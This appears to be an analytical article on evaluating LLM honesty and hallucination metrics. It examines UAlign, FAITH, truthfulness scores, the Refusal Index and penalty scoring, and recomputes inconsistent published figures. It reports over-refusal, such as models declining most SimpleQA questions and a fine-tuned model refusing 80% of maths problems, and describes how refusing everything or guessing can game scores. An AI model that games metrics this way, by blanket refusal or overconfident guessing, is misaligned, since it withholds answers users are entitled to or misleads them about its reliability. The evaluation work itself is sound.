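Kusuma and colleagues calculate "recall" the same way UAlign calculates precision, with refusals in the denominator, but they define the set of questions differently. They searched the training data of an open model, Pythia-12B, for documents containing the answers, and they include a question if they found such a document, even if the model never answers it correctly.

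### Truthfulness as a remedy

Truthfulness, the companion score that Xue and colleagues chose, corrects the ranking in the opening example because it gives credit for refusing unknown questions. The model that never refuses falls from 58.5% to 53.9%, and the cautious model rises to 69.0%.

However, truthfulness depends on the known share, which can greatly change how refusals affect the score. A model that refuses every question is counted right on the unknown ones and wrong on the known ones, so its score equals the unknown share. The next table varies only the known share and holds each model's precision and its refusal rate on unknown questions fixed.

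| | Precision | Unknown questions refused | Truthfulness if 70% are known | Truthfulness if 40% are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 20% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| Never refuses | 77.0% | 0% | 53.9% | 30.8% |
| Cautious | 60.0% | 90% | 69.0% | 78.0% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 30.0% | 60.0% |

When 700 of 1,000 questions are known, a model that refuses every question scores 30.0%, the worst result in the table. When 400 are known, it scores 60.0% and beats the original model by 18 points, even though it never gives a useful answer. The two models score the same when about 52% of the questions are known.

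On difficult test sets, a model can get a high truthfulness score by refusing every question. Xue and colleagues report a precision of 50.3% and a truthfulness of 20.1% for the untrained Llama-3-8B on NQ-Open. Truthfulness can't be lower than the share of known questions multiplied by precision, so at most 40% of those questions were known. Refusing every question would have scored at least 60% on truthfulness, more than twice the paper's best result for any method on that test set. Precision would have been zero, so reporting both scores would at least reveal the problem.

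The share of questions counted as known also depends on the labelling rule. In Kusuma and colleagues' test set, 94.7% of the questions are answerable from the training data. Under those labels, a model that refused every question would score only 5.3% on truthfulness. The same refusals could score far higher under a rule based on the model's sampled answers, because a model often fails to produce facts that appear in its training data.

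The known share also affects when a model should refuse in order to score well. Let *q* be the chance that a question is known, judged from whatever signals the model has about it, and let *p* be the chance of a right answer if it is known. An answer earns credit with probability *q* × *p*, and a refusal earns credit with probability 1 − *q*. Answering therefore has the higher expected truthfulness only if

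*q* × *p* > 1 − *q*

With *p* = 0.75, the model should answer when *q* is above about 57%. If it can't tell known questions from unknown ones at all, *q* is the known share, so the model should answer everything if that share is 70% and refuse everything if it is 40%. The rule ignores how much harm a wrong answer would do, which penalty scoring is meant to take into account.

Truthfulness gives no credit for correct answers to questions labeled unknown, to exclude lucky guesses, but these labels can become outdated. If a model learns a fact after the evaluator labels the questions, it still earns credit for declining to answer the question about that fact and none for answering it correctly.

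Xu and colleagues avoid this problem with a different score that they also call truthfulness. It counts both right answers and refusals as successes on every question, so it equals one minus the share of wrong answers. It needs no labels, but a model that refuses everything scores 100%. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-chat on arithmetic and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model refused about 80% of the questions and scored 84.5% on their truthfulness measure, while getting only 4.7% of the problems right.

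The reliability score averages truthfulness and plain accuracy, giving accuracy more weight the more the model refuses, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. The model that refused 80% of the problems scored 20.8%, compared with 35.2% before fine-tuning. The score doesn't distinguish refusing a known question from refusing an unknown one, so an evaluator still needs the six separate counts to see which facts the model withheld.

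## Published scores and how to check them

UAlign and FAITH report precision for the same two open models, Mistral-7B from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024. Both models are small and old, so the scores are better evidence about training methods than about leading systems. The most comparable figures for leading systems come from Calderon and colleagues' recall test, which was much harder.

Neither paper publishes the six counts, but many of them can be worked out from the pairs of precision and truthfulness scores. The counts and known shares below are inferences from the published percentages.

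### How the experiments worked

Xue and colleagues trained on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and NQ-Open, using half of the TriviaQA and NQ-Open training questions to save computation. They tested on 9,960 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ and 3,610 from NQ-Open. They also tested on LSQA, which they did not use in training and which has 1,025 questions about the UK and US, France, China, Japan and Thailand. Dong and colleagues used the same three training sources but replaced LSQA with 1,348 questions from WebQuestions, a collection of web queries from around 2013.

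The simplest baseline is few-shot prompting, which shows the model two worked examples without training it further. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce the reference answer to every question. R-Tuning does the same but replaces the answers to unknown questions with a refusal. RL-PPO is a reinforcement learning method that trains a separate reward model to tell right answers from wrong ones. It then uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. RLKF is similar, but its reward model also uses the language model's internal states.

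UAlign adds two numbers to the RL-PPO recipe, the share of sampled answers that were right and the semantic entropy of those answers. Computing the share for a new question requires the reference answer, so Xue and colleagues train two estimators to predict the numbers from the question alone. The reward model and the model being trained both take the numbers as input alongside the question. A penalty keeps the trained model from drifting too far from the original.

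FAITH replaces the numbers with one of four phrases, such as one for having the knowledge and being honest about it. The choice depends on whether any of the six sampled answers was right and whether they all had the same meaning. A correct answer earns one point, and the score also includes +2 or +1 for known questions and −1 or −2 for unknown ones. The higher value in each pair applies when the sampled answers agree.

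In the printed formula, the bonus depends only on the question, although Dong and colleagues say that this reward encourages answers that fit the model's state of knowledge. Every answer to the same question gets the same bonus, so a right answer is always worth exactly one point more than a wrong one, and a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer. According to the paper, FAITH also fine-tunes on the reference answer even when the question is unknown. Training as described therefore does little to encourage refusal.

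### The scores

The table gives selected results as published, in percent. The averages cover TriviaQA, SciQ and NQ-Open.

| Method | Llama-3, TriviaQA precision | Llama-3, TriviaQA truthfulness | Llama-3, average precision | Mistral, TriviaQA precision | Mistral, TriviaQA truthfulness | Mistral, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 76.15 | 56.55 | 65.62 | 77.92 | 55.14 | 66.21 |
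| Fine-tuning | 70.80 | 52.57 | 61.46 | 74.57 | 54.77 | 63.74 |
| R-Tuning | 72.93 | 55.44 | 64.04 | 67.70 | 52.25 | 59.49 |
| UAlign | 79.14 | 57.04 | 70.72 | 82.10 | 59.05 | 70.82 |
| FAITH without retrieval | 82.95 | 59.80 | 73.79 | 87.00 | 60.58 | 72.43 |
| FAITH | 84.19 | 60.69 | 74.26 | 87.20 | 60.72 | 72.22 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left both Llama-3 and Mistral with lower precision than prompting them with two worked examples did. R-Tuning recovered part of the loss on Llama-3, but on Mistral it had the lowest average precision of any method in UAlign's table.

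UAlign has the highest average in that table for both models, but a prompt alone sometimes scored higher. On NQ-Open, prompting with worked examples that recall relevant facts before answering slightly outscored UAlign with both models. On LSQA with Mistral, it scored 79.24 against UAlign's 76.29. Most of UAlign's gain seems to come from the predicted share of right answers. Removing that share lowered precision on TriviaQA with Llama-3 from 79.14 to 74.13. Removing the entropy instead lowered precision by less than a point and raised truthfulness from 57.04 to 57.69.

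On the same test, FAITH reached a precision of 81.24 after fine-tuning with the phrases, 82.95 after reinforcement learning and 84.19 after retrieval. Retrieval can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Of the answers whose correctness it changed, 87.0% went from wrong to right on TriviaQA, but only 40.3% did on SciQ. The SciQ figure is consistent with the results for Mistral, whose precision there fell from 83.68 to 81.42, but not with those for Llama-3, whose precision rose slightly. Dong and colleagues don't say which model the percentages describe.

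### Averages and rounding

The quickest check is to recompute the averages. UAlign's printed average precision with Mistral is 70.82, but its scores on the three test sets (82.10, 73.21 and 54.17) average 69.83. FAITH's table repeats the 70.82, so adding retrieval to UAlign appears to lower the average to 70.48, even though it raises precision on all three test sets.

FAITH's own averages with Llama-3 match the individual scores only if the NQ-Open entries for FAITH with and without retrieval are swapped. According to the entries as printed, retrieval raised precision on NQ-Open from 57.99 to 58.13 and truthfulness from 26.52 to 27.58, but if the averages are right, it lowered both by the same amounts. The version of the paper published in July 2026 has the same figures as Dong and colleagues' April preprint.

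A published score can also be checked against the number of test questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, each question is worth 0.1 percentage points of truthfulness, so a single run can score 49.9% or 50.0% but not a value between them. FAITH's truthfulness on SciQ with Llama-3 is 49.99%. An average over several runs could produce that number, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs.

### Recovering the number of known questions

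Truthfulness, as the first section showed, equals *s* × Precision + (1 − *s*) × *r*, where *s* is the known share and *r* is the share of unknown questions that the model refuses. If the model refuses none of them, the second term vanishes and

Known share = Truthfulness / Precision

This should nearly hold for a model that has seen no examples of refusals and has not been trained to refuse, as with few-shot prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. If the evaluator used the same list of known questions for both methods, their ratios should agree, and for Llama-3 they do.

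| Test set | Few-shot prompting | Fine-tuning | Known questions implied by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56.55 / 76.15 = 74.3% | 52.57 / 70.80 = 74.3% | 7,396 of 9,960 |
| SciQ | 44.30 / 70.43 = 62.9% | 45.40 / 72.18 = 62.9% | 629 of 1,000 |
| NQ-Open | 20.11 / 50.28 = 40.0% | 16.57 / 41.41 = 40.0% | 1,444 of 3,610 |
| LSQA | 52.98 / 77.35 = 68.5% | 46.63 / 68.09 = 68.5% | 702 of 1,025 |

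The two methods gave different numbers of right answers, so the calculated scores are unlikely to match the published ones by luck. On SciQ, for example, 443 right answers out of 629 is 70.43% and 454 out of 629 is 72.18%, both as published.

R-Tuning's SciQ scores are also consistent with 629 known questions and no refusals among the 371 unknown ones. R-Tuning is designed to teach refusal, and this apparent lack of refusals is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the method may make models too conservative.

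However, the inferred list for TriviaQA does not match the paper's stated rule. Xue and colleagues' sampling counts show that at least 7,556 TriviaQA questions pass the one-in-ten rule for the untrained Llama-3, but the list inferred from the scores has only 7,396. The labels used to compute the scores may come from a different sampling run or a stricter matching rule.

Even the number of draws is unclear. Dong and colleagues quote a UAlign training prompt with a confidence of 0.833. Five right answers out of six would give that score, but ten draws can't, so Dong and colleagues may have based their statement that UAlign used six draws on its data or code. The same prompt gives an entropy of zero, meaning all the answers had the same meaning. If one of the six was marked wrong, the grader probably made a mistake.

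### Scores that fall below the floor

Once the known share is fixed, the formula gives the share of unknown questions that each method refused:

*r* = (Truthfulness − *s* × Precision) / (1 − *s*)

The table applies it to Llama-3 on TriviaQA, with 7,396 known questions and 2,564 unknown ones.

| Method | Precision | Truthfulness | Implied share of unknown questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 72.93 | 55.44 | 5.0% |
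| Few-shot prompting with a refusal example | 69.17 | 54.10 | 10.6% |
| Few-shot prompting with recalled facts | 66.68 | 53.37 | 15.0% |
| RLKF | 77.12 | 56.07 | −4.6% |
| RL-PPO | 76.32 | 55.19 | −5.8% |
| UAlign | 79.14 | 57.04 | −6.7% |

On a fixed list of questions, truthfulness can't be lower than the known share multiplied by precision, because the number of refused questions can't be negative. For UAlign that floor is 0.743 × 79.14%, or 58.8%, but the published truthfulness is 57.04%. Excluding the few-shot and fine-tuned scores used to determine the known shares, truthfulness is below its floor in 13 of the remaining 32 pairs of scores for Llama-3 in UAlign's main comparison, so the problem isn't limited to one misprinted cell.

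One possible explanation is that the scoring code dropped refused known questions from the denominator, as the paper's commentary on over-conservative methods suggests. UAlign's truthfulness score allows at most 5,681 right answers to known questions. If those make up 79.14% of the known questions it answered, it answered about 7,178 of them and refused about 218. If it also refused some unknown questions, the number of refused known questions would be higher. Dropped refusals don't easily explain why few-shot prompting with recalled facts also falls below its floor on LSQA, since that prompt doesn't encourage refusals.

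The other explanation is that Xue and colleagues drew up a new list of known questions for each method. UAlign's two scores would then imply a known share of at most 72.1%, below the untrained model's 74.3%. But in their own samples, at least 7,844 TriviaQA questions pass the one-in-ten rule after UAlign training, up from at least 7,556. A list based on those samples would cover at least 78.8% of the test set and raise the floor to 62.3%, which makes the contradiction worse. New lists could explain the scores only if they came from other samples or another labelling rule.

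Xue and colleagues don't settle the matter in the paper, but they point to a public code repository. The scoring script would be the natural place to look, along with the label files if they were released.

The choice of question list affects the main result, which is that UAlign's published precision on TriviaQA is 3.0 points above few-shot prompting. If both methods used the list of 7,396 questions, UAlign answered at most 5,681 known questions correctly and few-shot prompting answered 5,632. By the printed formula, UAlign's precision would then be at most 76.8%, only 0.7 points above few-shot prompting. If each method had its own list, the 3.0-point difference reflects changes in both the model and the questions.

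### Two lists in one table

Four baselines in FAITH's table have the same scores on the three main test sets as in UAlign's table: few-shot prompting with recalled facts, fine-tuning, UAlign itself and a preference-training method called RL-DPO. Copying published scores is normal, but precision depends on which questions are listed as known, and the two papers seem to have used different lists.

The clearest case is Mistral on NQ-Open, which Dong and colleagues mention as the exception to FAITH's lead in precision.

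| Method | Precision | Truthfulness | Truthfulness / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAlign, copied scores | 54.17 | 19.64 | 36.3% |
| UAlign without reinforcement learning, run by Dong and colleagues | 43.32 | 21.55 | 49.7% |
| FAITH without reinforcement learning or retrieval | 46.16 | 22.96 | 49.7% |
| FAITH | 48.05 | 23.91 | 49.8% |

A change in the list of known questions is a simpler explanation than reinforcement learning for UAlign's 11-point gain in precision and 2-point drop in truthfulness. The new runs all imply that about half the questions were known, while the copied scores imply about 36%, and a longer list usually contains more questions that are hard for the model. FAITH may therefore be no less precise than UAlign on this test, despite its lower score. Its higher truthfulness doesn't prove that it is better, because a longer list also lets more right answers count towards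 truthfulness.

Comparisons between rows that share a list are safer. FAITH without reinforcement learning or retrieval beats the corresponding version of UAlign by 2.8 points in precision and 1.4 in truthfulness, and their ratios agree. This is reasonable evidence that the phrases work better than the numbers for this model and test set.

### FAITH's results with more draws

Dong and colleagues also trained Llama-3 without retrieval, using 6, 8, 10 and 12 sampled answers per question. They conclude that using more than six brings no noticeable improvement in precision or truthfulness. That is roughly true of precision, but truthfulness on SciQ rose by 5.7 points, almost three times FAITH's 2.0-point lead over UAlign on the same test.

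| K | SciQ precision | SciQ truthfulness | Implied known questions (of 1,000) | WebQuestions precision | WebQuestions truthfulness | Implied known questions (of 1,348) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80.29 | 49.70 | 619 | 67.31 | 33.75 | 676 |
| 8 | 81.52 | 54.70 | 671 | 67.42 | 37.76 | 755 |
| 10 | 80.94 | 55.20 | 682 | 67.10 | 38.43 | 772 |
| 12 | 80.76 | 55.40 | 686 | 66.15 | 38.28 | 780 |

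The known counts depend on the assumption that the models refused no unknown questions, which is plausible given how FAITH trains them. The published scores also support it, because in all eight cases a whole number of known questions reproduces both scores to the last decimal. If the assumption were false, each case would have only about a one in ten chance of matching by luck.

The paper mentions a larger K only for preparing the training data, but the ratios suggest that the labels on the test questions changed too. More draws put more questions on the known list, and right answers to the added questions then count towards truthfulness. If precision on SciQ had stayed at 80.29% while the list grew from 619 to 686 questions, right answers to known questions would have risen from 497 to about 551, and the actual figure at K = 12 was 554. Nearly all of the gain could therefore come from counting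 more questions as known. On WebQuestions, precision fell by 1.2 points, so the longer list accounts for more than the whole gain.

Better answers may still have contributed, because a new model was trained for each K. The published scores can't show how much, because they leave out right answers to unknown questions (UC). If the K = 6 model already correctly answered many of the questions later counted as known, relabelling only moved those answers from UC to KC.

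The K = 6 results may also differ from the rest for some reason other than the number of draws. On SciQ, the known list grew by 52 questions between K = 6 and K = 8, but by only 11 and then 4 with the next two increases in K. Questions that fail six draws mostly have low success rates, so the additions should taper off more slowly than that. Particularly helpful worked examples in the seventh and eighth draws could explain the jump. On NQ-Open, however, the implied known share fell from 45.7% at K = 6 to 41.9% at K = 8 before rising again. Helpful examples couldn't explain that fall, because adding draws to the same sample can only lengthen the known list.

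The truthfulness score of 26.52% on NQ-Open at K = 6 is also suspicious. On 3,610 questions, 957 successes give 26.51% and 958 give 26.54%, so no whole number of successes gives 26.52%. The scores for the other three values of K each match a whole number of successes.

Leaving out K = 6 removes most of the increase. From K = 8 to K = 12, truthfulness on SciQ rose by 0.7 points and the known list grew by 15 questions, while precision fell by 0.8 points. Dong and colleagues could find out whether any of the four models is better by scoring them all on one list, such as the longest.

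## What to report beside precision when comparing models

Each model has its own list of known questions, so two precision scores usually come from different sets of questions. Suppose an evaluator gives models A and B the same 1,000 questions. A knows 400 of them and answers 360 of those correctly, a precision of 90%. B knows 800 and answers 640 of those correctly, a precision of 80%. Despite its lower precision, B knows twice as many questions and may even do better than A on the questions that A knows.

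Suppose B knows all 400 of A's questions and 400 more obscure ones. The right answers could then fall like this:

| Questions | Number | Right answers from A | Right answers from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models know | 400 | 360 (90%) | 380 (95%) |
| Only B knows | 400 | 8 (2%) | 260 (65%) |
| Neither knows | 200 | 2 (1%) | 5 (2.5%) |

B is 5 points better on the questions both models know. Its precision is lower only because its list includes 400 harder questions that aren't on A's list. A reader who sees only the two precision scores and the known shares can't tell which model is better on the shared questions, because B could have the same scores with anywhere from 240 (60%) to all 400 shared questions right.

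An evaluator should therefore publish the known share beside each precision score (40% for A and 80% for B), along with all six counts, so that readers can calculate most other scores. For two unrelated models, the score on the questions both models know is the fairest test of which one expresses its knowledge better.

In this example, the shared set covers only half of what B knows. It leaves out the 400 questions on which B gives 260 right answers and A gives 8, and that difference may be the main reason to choose B. The shared set also over-represents well-known facts, because obscure ones are more likely to be on only one model's list. Models recall well-known facts more reliably, so scores on the shared set will tend to be high and close together.

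When models are compared only on questions they all know, adding a model can shrink the set of shared questions but never enlarge it. In a comparison of ten models, one that knows little can severely limit the questions on which the other nine are compared. Comparing the models in pairs avoids this, but each pair then has its own set of questions, and the results may not form a consistent ranking. Reports should give the number of shared questions beside every such score.

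An evaluator who has kept each question's success rate from the labelling pass can also compare models within bands, such as the questions that each model got right in eight or more of ten draws. This comparison uses every question on both models' lists of known questions. If A and B score the same within every band, B's lower precision comes entirely from having a larger proportion of its known questions in the lower bands.

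### Scores that combine answers and refusals

Suppose the six counts for the two models are these:

| | KC | KI | KR | UC | UI | UR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 140 | 450 |
| B | 640 | 140 | 20 | 5 | 155 | 40 |

A refuses 480 questions and B refuses 60. The next table gives five scores based on these counts. "Right" includes correct answers to both known and unknown questions.

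| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | KC / known questions | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy | Right / all questions | 37.0% | 64.5% |
| Self-knowledge rate | (KC + UR) / all questions | 81.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | Right / (all questions − refusals) | 71.2% | 68.6% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2 × right / (2 × all questions − refusals) | 48.7% | 66.5% |

BeHonest's self-knowledge rate has the same formula as truthfulness, so a model can also raise it by knowing more. Chern and colleagues also tested their nine models on a separate set of 7,648 questions that no model could answer, such as whether humanity will ever discover alien life. Mistral-7b refused 50.0% of these, the most of any model, and ChatGPT refused 21.8%, the fewest. But ChatGPT had the higher self-knowledge rate on the answerable questions, 47.0% against Mistral-7b's 36.6%. The two results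 don't strictly conflict, because questions with no answer differ from questions whose answer a model doesn't know, but they suggest that a high self-knowledge rate is poor evidence that a model will admit ignorance.

Accuracy on attempted questions tells a user how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. Its weakness is that a model can raise it by answering only the easiest questions. SimpleQA's F-score tries to correct this by taking the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model that answers very little can't score well. The formula simplifies to

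F-score = right / (right + wrong + refusals / 2)

A refusal therefore adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer does. This small discount encourages guessing. If a model replaces a refusal with an answer that has a probability *p* of being right, the numerator rises by *p* on average and the denominator by one half. The F-score goes up whenever

*p* > F-score / 2

Model A, with an F-score of 48.7%, would raise that score by answering any question on which it has more than about a 24% chance of being right. This threshold can never exceed 50%, and it is lowest for the models with the lowest F-scores. The F-score is a reasonable summary for someone who wants many right answers and doesn't mind some wrong ones, but not for someone who needs a model to not answer when it is unsure.

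### Changes in refusals after training

Yang and colleagues compare a model's answers before and after training, which removes the problem of unrelated lists. They sort each question by whether the original model answered it correctly, answered it incorrectly or refused it, and by what the trained model did. They then compute two rates:

Prudence = refusals / (refusals + wrong answers), over questions the original model did not answer correctly

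Over-conservativeness = refusals / all questions the original model answered correctly

Prudence excludes questions that the original model failed and the trained model gets right, because the trained model no longer has any ignorance to admit. An honesty score averages prudence with one minus over-conservativeness. A model that refuses every question scores 50%, as does one that never refuses. Unlike truthfulness, the honesty score therefore gives no advantage to a model that refuses everything on a difficult test set.

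Training on every sampled answer as a separate example shows the trade-off. Compared with the one-in-ten rule, it raised both rates, but prudence rose more, so the honesty score went from 68.9% to 75.9%. Readers may disagree about whether that trade was worthwhile, because weighting the two rates equally is only one choice.

Neither rate counts facts that the model used to state correctly and now gets wrong. Suppose the original model answered 600 questions correctly, and of those the trained model answers 480 correctly, gets 60 wrong and refuses 60. Over-conservativeness is 60/600, or 10%, and precision on those questions is 480/600, or 80%. If another 100 of the correct answers had become wrong after training, precision would drop to 63.3%, but over-conservativeness and the honesty score would stay the same. Yang and colleagues use overall accuracy to check for such losses, but correct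 answers to questions the original model missed can offset them. Precision on the questions the original model answered correctly is a more direct check.

Both rates also label each question from a single greedy answer, so a weakly held fact could fall on either side of the line.

### The Refusal Index

A model that refuses half of all questions at random has the same refusal rate as one that refuses the hardest half. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, proposes a Refusal Index to measure how well a model chooses which questions to refuse, separately from how often it refuses. The index is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it errs. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse a question it is more likely to get wrong,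 and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

The printed definition counts a refusal as an error, which would link the two probabilities automatically, so even a model whose refusals were unrelated to difficulty would get a positive score. The estimation method avoids this by determining what the model would have answered.

The method needs two passes. In the first, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, the evaluator asks only the refused questions again, with a prompt that forbids refusal, and grades the forced answers. This sorts the questions into four groups by whether the model first refused and whether its answer was right.

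These groups show what happened once, not the underlying probabilities, so the researchers add a statistical assumption. They suppose that each question has a hidden refusal score and a hidden difficulty score, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the refusal score passes one threshold and errs when the difficulty score passes another. The overall refusal and error rates fix the thresholds, and the evaluator chooses the ρ that best reproduces the four groups. A standard formula converts it into a rank correlation:

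Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

For example, a model that would get 500 of 1,000 questions wrong if it had to answer them all might refuse exactly 500.

| Refused questions it would have got wrong | Refused questions it would have got right | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.30 |
| 350 | 150 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0 | 1 |

An index of 0.30 therefore means something quite modest. In this example, two out of every five refusals withhold a right answer.

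The researchers tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA. The table shows five of them, with 95% intervals for the index.

| Model | Right | Refused | Right among attempted | F-score | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 59% | 45% | 0.33 (0.30–0.37) |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 36% | 35% | 0.28 (0.19–0.37) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 58% | 15% | 0.52 (0.45–0.60) |
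| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 14% | 10% | 0.12 (0.03–0.20) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 37% | 5% | 0.52 (0.41–0.63) |

The two Claude models score highest of the 16 on the index, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scores lowest. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B are almost equally accurate on the questions they attempt, but Claude Sonnet 4 attempts so few that its F-score is a third of Qwen's. Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index. In the study, a model's family predicted the index better than its size or accuracy did, although eight of the nine families had only one or two models.

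They also ran five models with four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees, to see whether the index stayed the same. Between prompts, the F-score varied by 22% of its average and the index by 9% of its own. The index was least stable for Gemma-3-12B, where it varied by 23%. This supports the claim that a prompt can make a model refuse more often without improving its choice of what to refuse.

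Four other datasets tested refusal in different settings, though the published results cover only five models. The average index was 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, 0.56 when the prompt included a document with a false claim, 0.24 when it included conflicting documents, and 0.32 when the relevant passage was missing. The researchers had no correct answers for the questions with conflicting documents or missing passages, so they mixed them in equal proportion with the Wikipedia questions. The two lowest figures therefore partly reflect how well a model distinguishes these questions from the Wikipedia ones.

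To check the index, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and directly measured how well a model's tendency to answer predicted a right answer. Across models, the index had a correlation of 0.85 with this measure, which takes much more compute. However, the index ranked models less consistently than simpler scores did. Across eight test conditions, agreement between rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 for the index and 0.90 for the F-score. When the researchers controlled for accuracy and refusal rate, the index had the highest agreement, at 0.49, and the F-score fell to 0.39. The index seems to capture something the other scores miss, but a ranking from one test set may not hold on another.

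The assumption of a normal distribution is hard to test. The researchers found that it fitted better on average than three alternatives. But once the refusal and error rates are fixed, the four groups contain only one free number, and most statistical models with one adjustable parameter can match it exactly. The index also needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to be as stable, and it can't be estimated for a language model that refuses nothing or everything. The published code returns zero in both cases, which a reader could mistake for random refusal.

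Some published figures also need care. Gemma-3-12B's index on SimpleQA is 0.25, outside its 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19. A column of "weighted" scores should balance right answers against attempts, but it contains only the share of wrong answers with a minus sign.

The index can't replace precision, because it measures only whether a model refuses the right questions. A wrong answer counts the same on a known question as on an unknown one. The two passes are still useful for precision, because the forced answers give an evaluator some evidence of which known facts a cautious model is withholding.

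### Penalising wrong answers

Right-or-wrong grading gives zero for both wrong answers and refusals. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this rewards overconfidence. Other researchers have since taken up the argument, including Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average and a refusal earns nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than refusing. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

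The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, an answer earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than the zero for refusing only if

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, answering is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%. An evaluator can also choose the penalty based on the reliability a task requires. If the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, the penalty should be 0.9/0.1, or 9.

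The choice of penalty can reverse a comparison. The last two columns give the net score per 100 questions for models A and B.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 37.0 | 64.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 22.0 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 75% | −8.0 | −24.0 |

B gives 275 more right answers than A and 145 more wrong ones, so A moves ahead once the penalty per wrong answer exceeds 275/145, or about 1.9. At a penalty of 3, both models do worse than one that refuses everything. A model told about the penalty might refuse more and recover some of the loss, so the evaluator should state the rule in the prompt. Even then, a model can apply the rule well only if it can judge its chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time when it estimates 80% will answer too often.

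A penalty score is probably more useful than precision for choosing a model for a particular job, because it reflects both how much the model knows and how much harm its errors do. The score doesn't show how to fix those errors, though. Of B's 295 wrong answers, 140 are on questions it knows and 155 on questions it doesn't, but the score would be the same if all 295 were on questions it doesn't know.

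### What evaluators published in 2026

AA-Omniscience is a prominent test that uses a penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the main score is

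Net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

This is a penalty of 1. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) uses the same formula, without partially correct answers, under the name "effective reliability". At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

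Scores have risen a great deal since. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Gemini leads when each wrong answer loses one point, but Claude Fable 5.1 would lead if the penalty were below about half a point.

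Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It describes this rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have refused or admitted ignorance. That description treats every failure as a gap in knowledge. For model B in the example above, the rate would be 295/355, or 83%, even though nearly half of those wrong answers are on questions it knows. A model can also get a very low rate by rarely answering. Before version 1.1, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

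SimpleQA Verified is a corrected set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA. When it appeared in 2025, the best F-score on it was 55.6%. The research organisation Epoch AI runs its own version. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, models given only the question refused at very different rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, after trying nine wordings on 12 models, Epoch AI added an instruction not to abstain and retired the old scores. The new accuracy figures better measure what each model can answer when told not to abstain, but they can't show whether it would have declined at the right times.

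Other evaluations use only questions that a model should decline. Şenol and colleagues wrote 3,000 questions about invented things, events after a model's training, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. They treat all of these as unknown without testing what each model knows. This is safe for invented things but less so for obscure facts, which a model may have learned. Composite scores for 14 models ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. One of the three component scores is the share of replies that abstain or hedge, so a model loses credit on it for stating an obscure fact correctly and without hedging. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* covers unanswerable and underspecified questions from 20 datasets, and its "precision" describes refusals.

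The most similar recent measure to precision over known questions may be Humanity's First Exam, from Google DeepMind. It measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and the best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Most models probably know the answers to easy questions, so repeated failures would point to trouble expressing that knowledge. But even if a question is easy in general, a particular model may not know the answer.

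None of these evaluations, as described, first tests which questions each model knows and then scores known and unknown questions separately. Readers can use them to compare how often models answer correctly, answer incorrectly or don't answer, but not to calculate precision over known questions.

### A reporting checklist

Any comparison that includes precision should report the rule for labelling questions as known, and the prompts, temperature and grader used in both passes. It should also report whether the models could think before answering or use retrieval, and include an interval around each score. What else to report depends on the purpose of the comparison.

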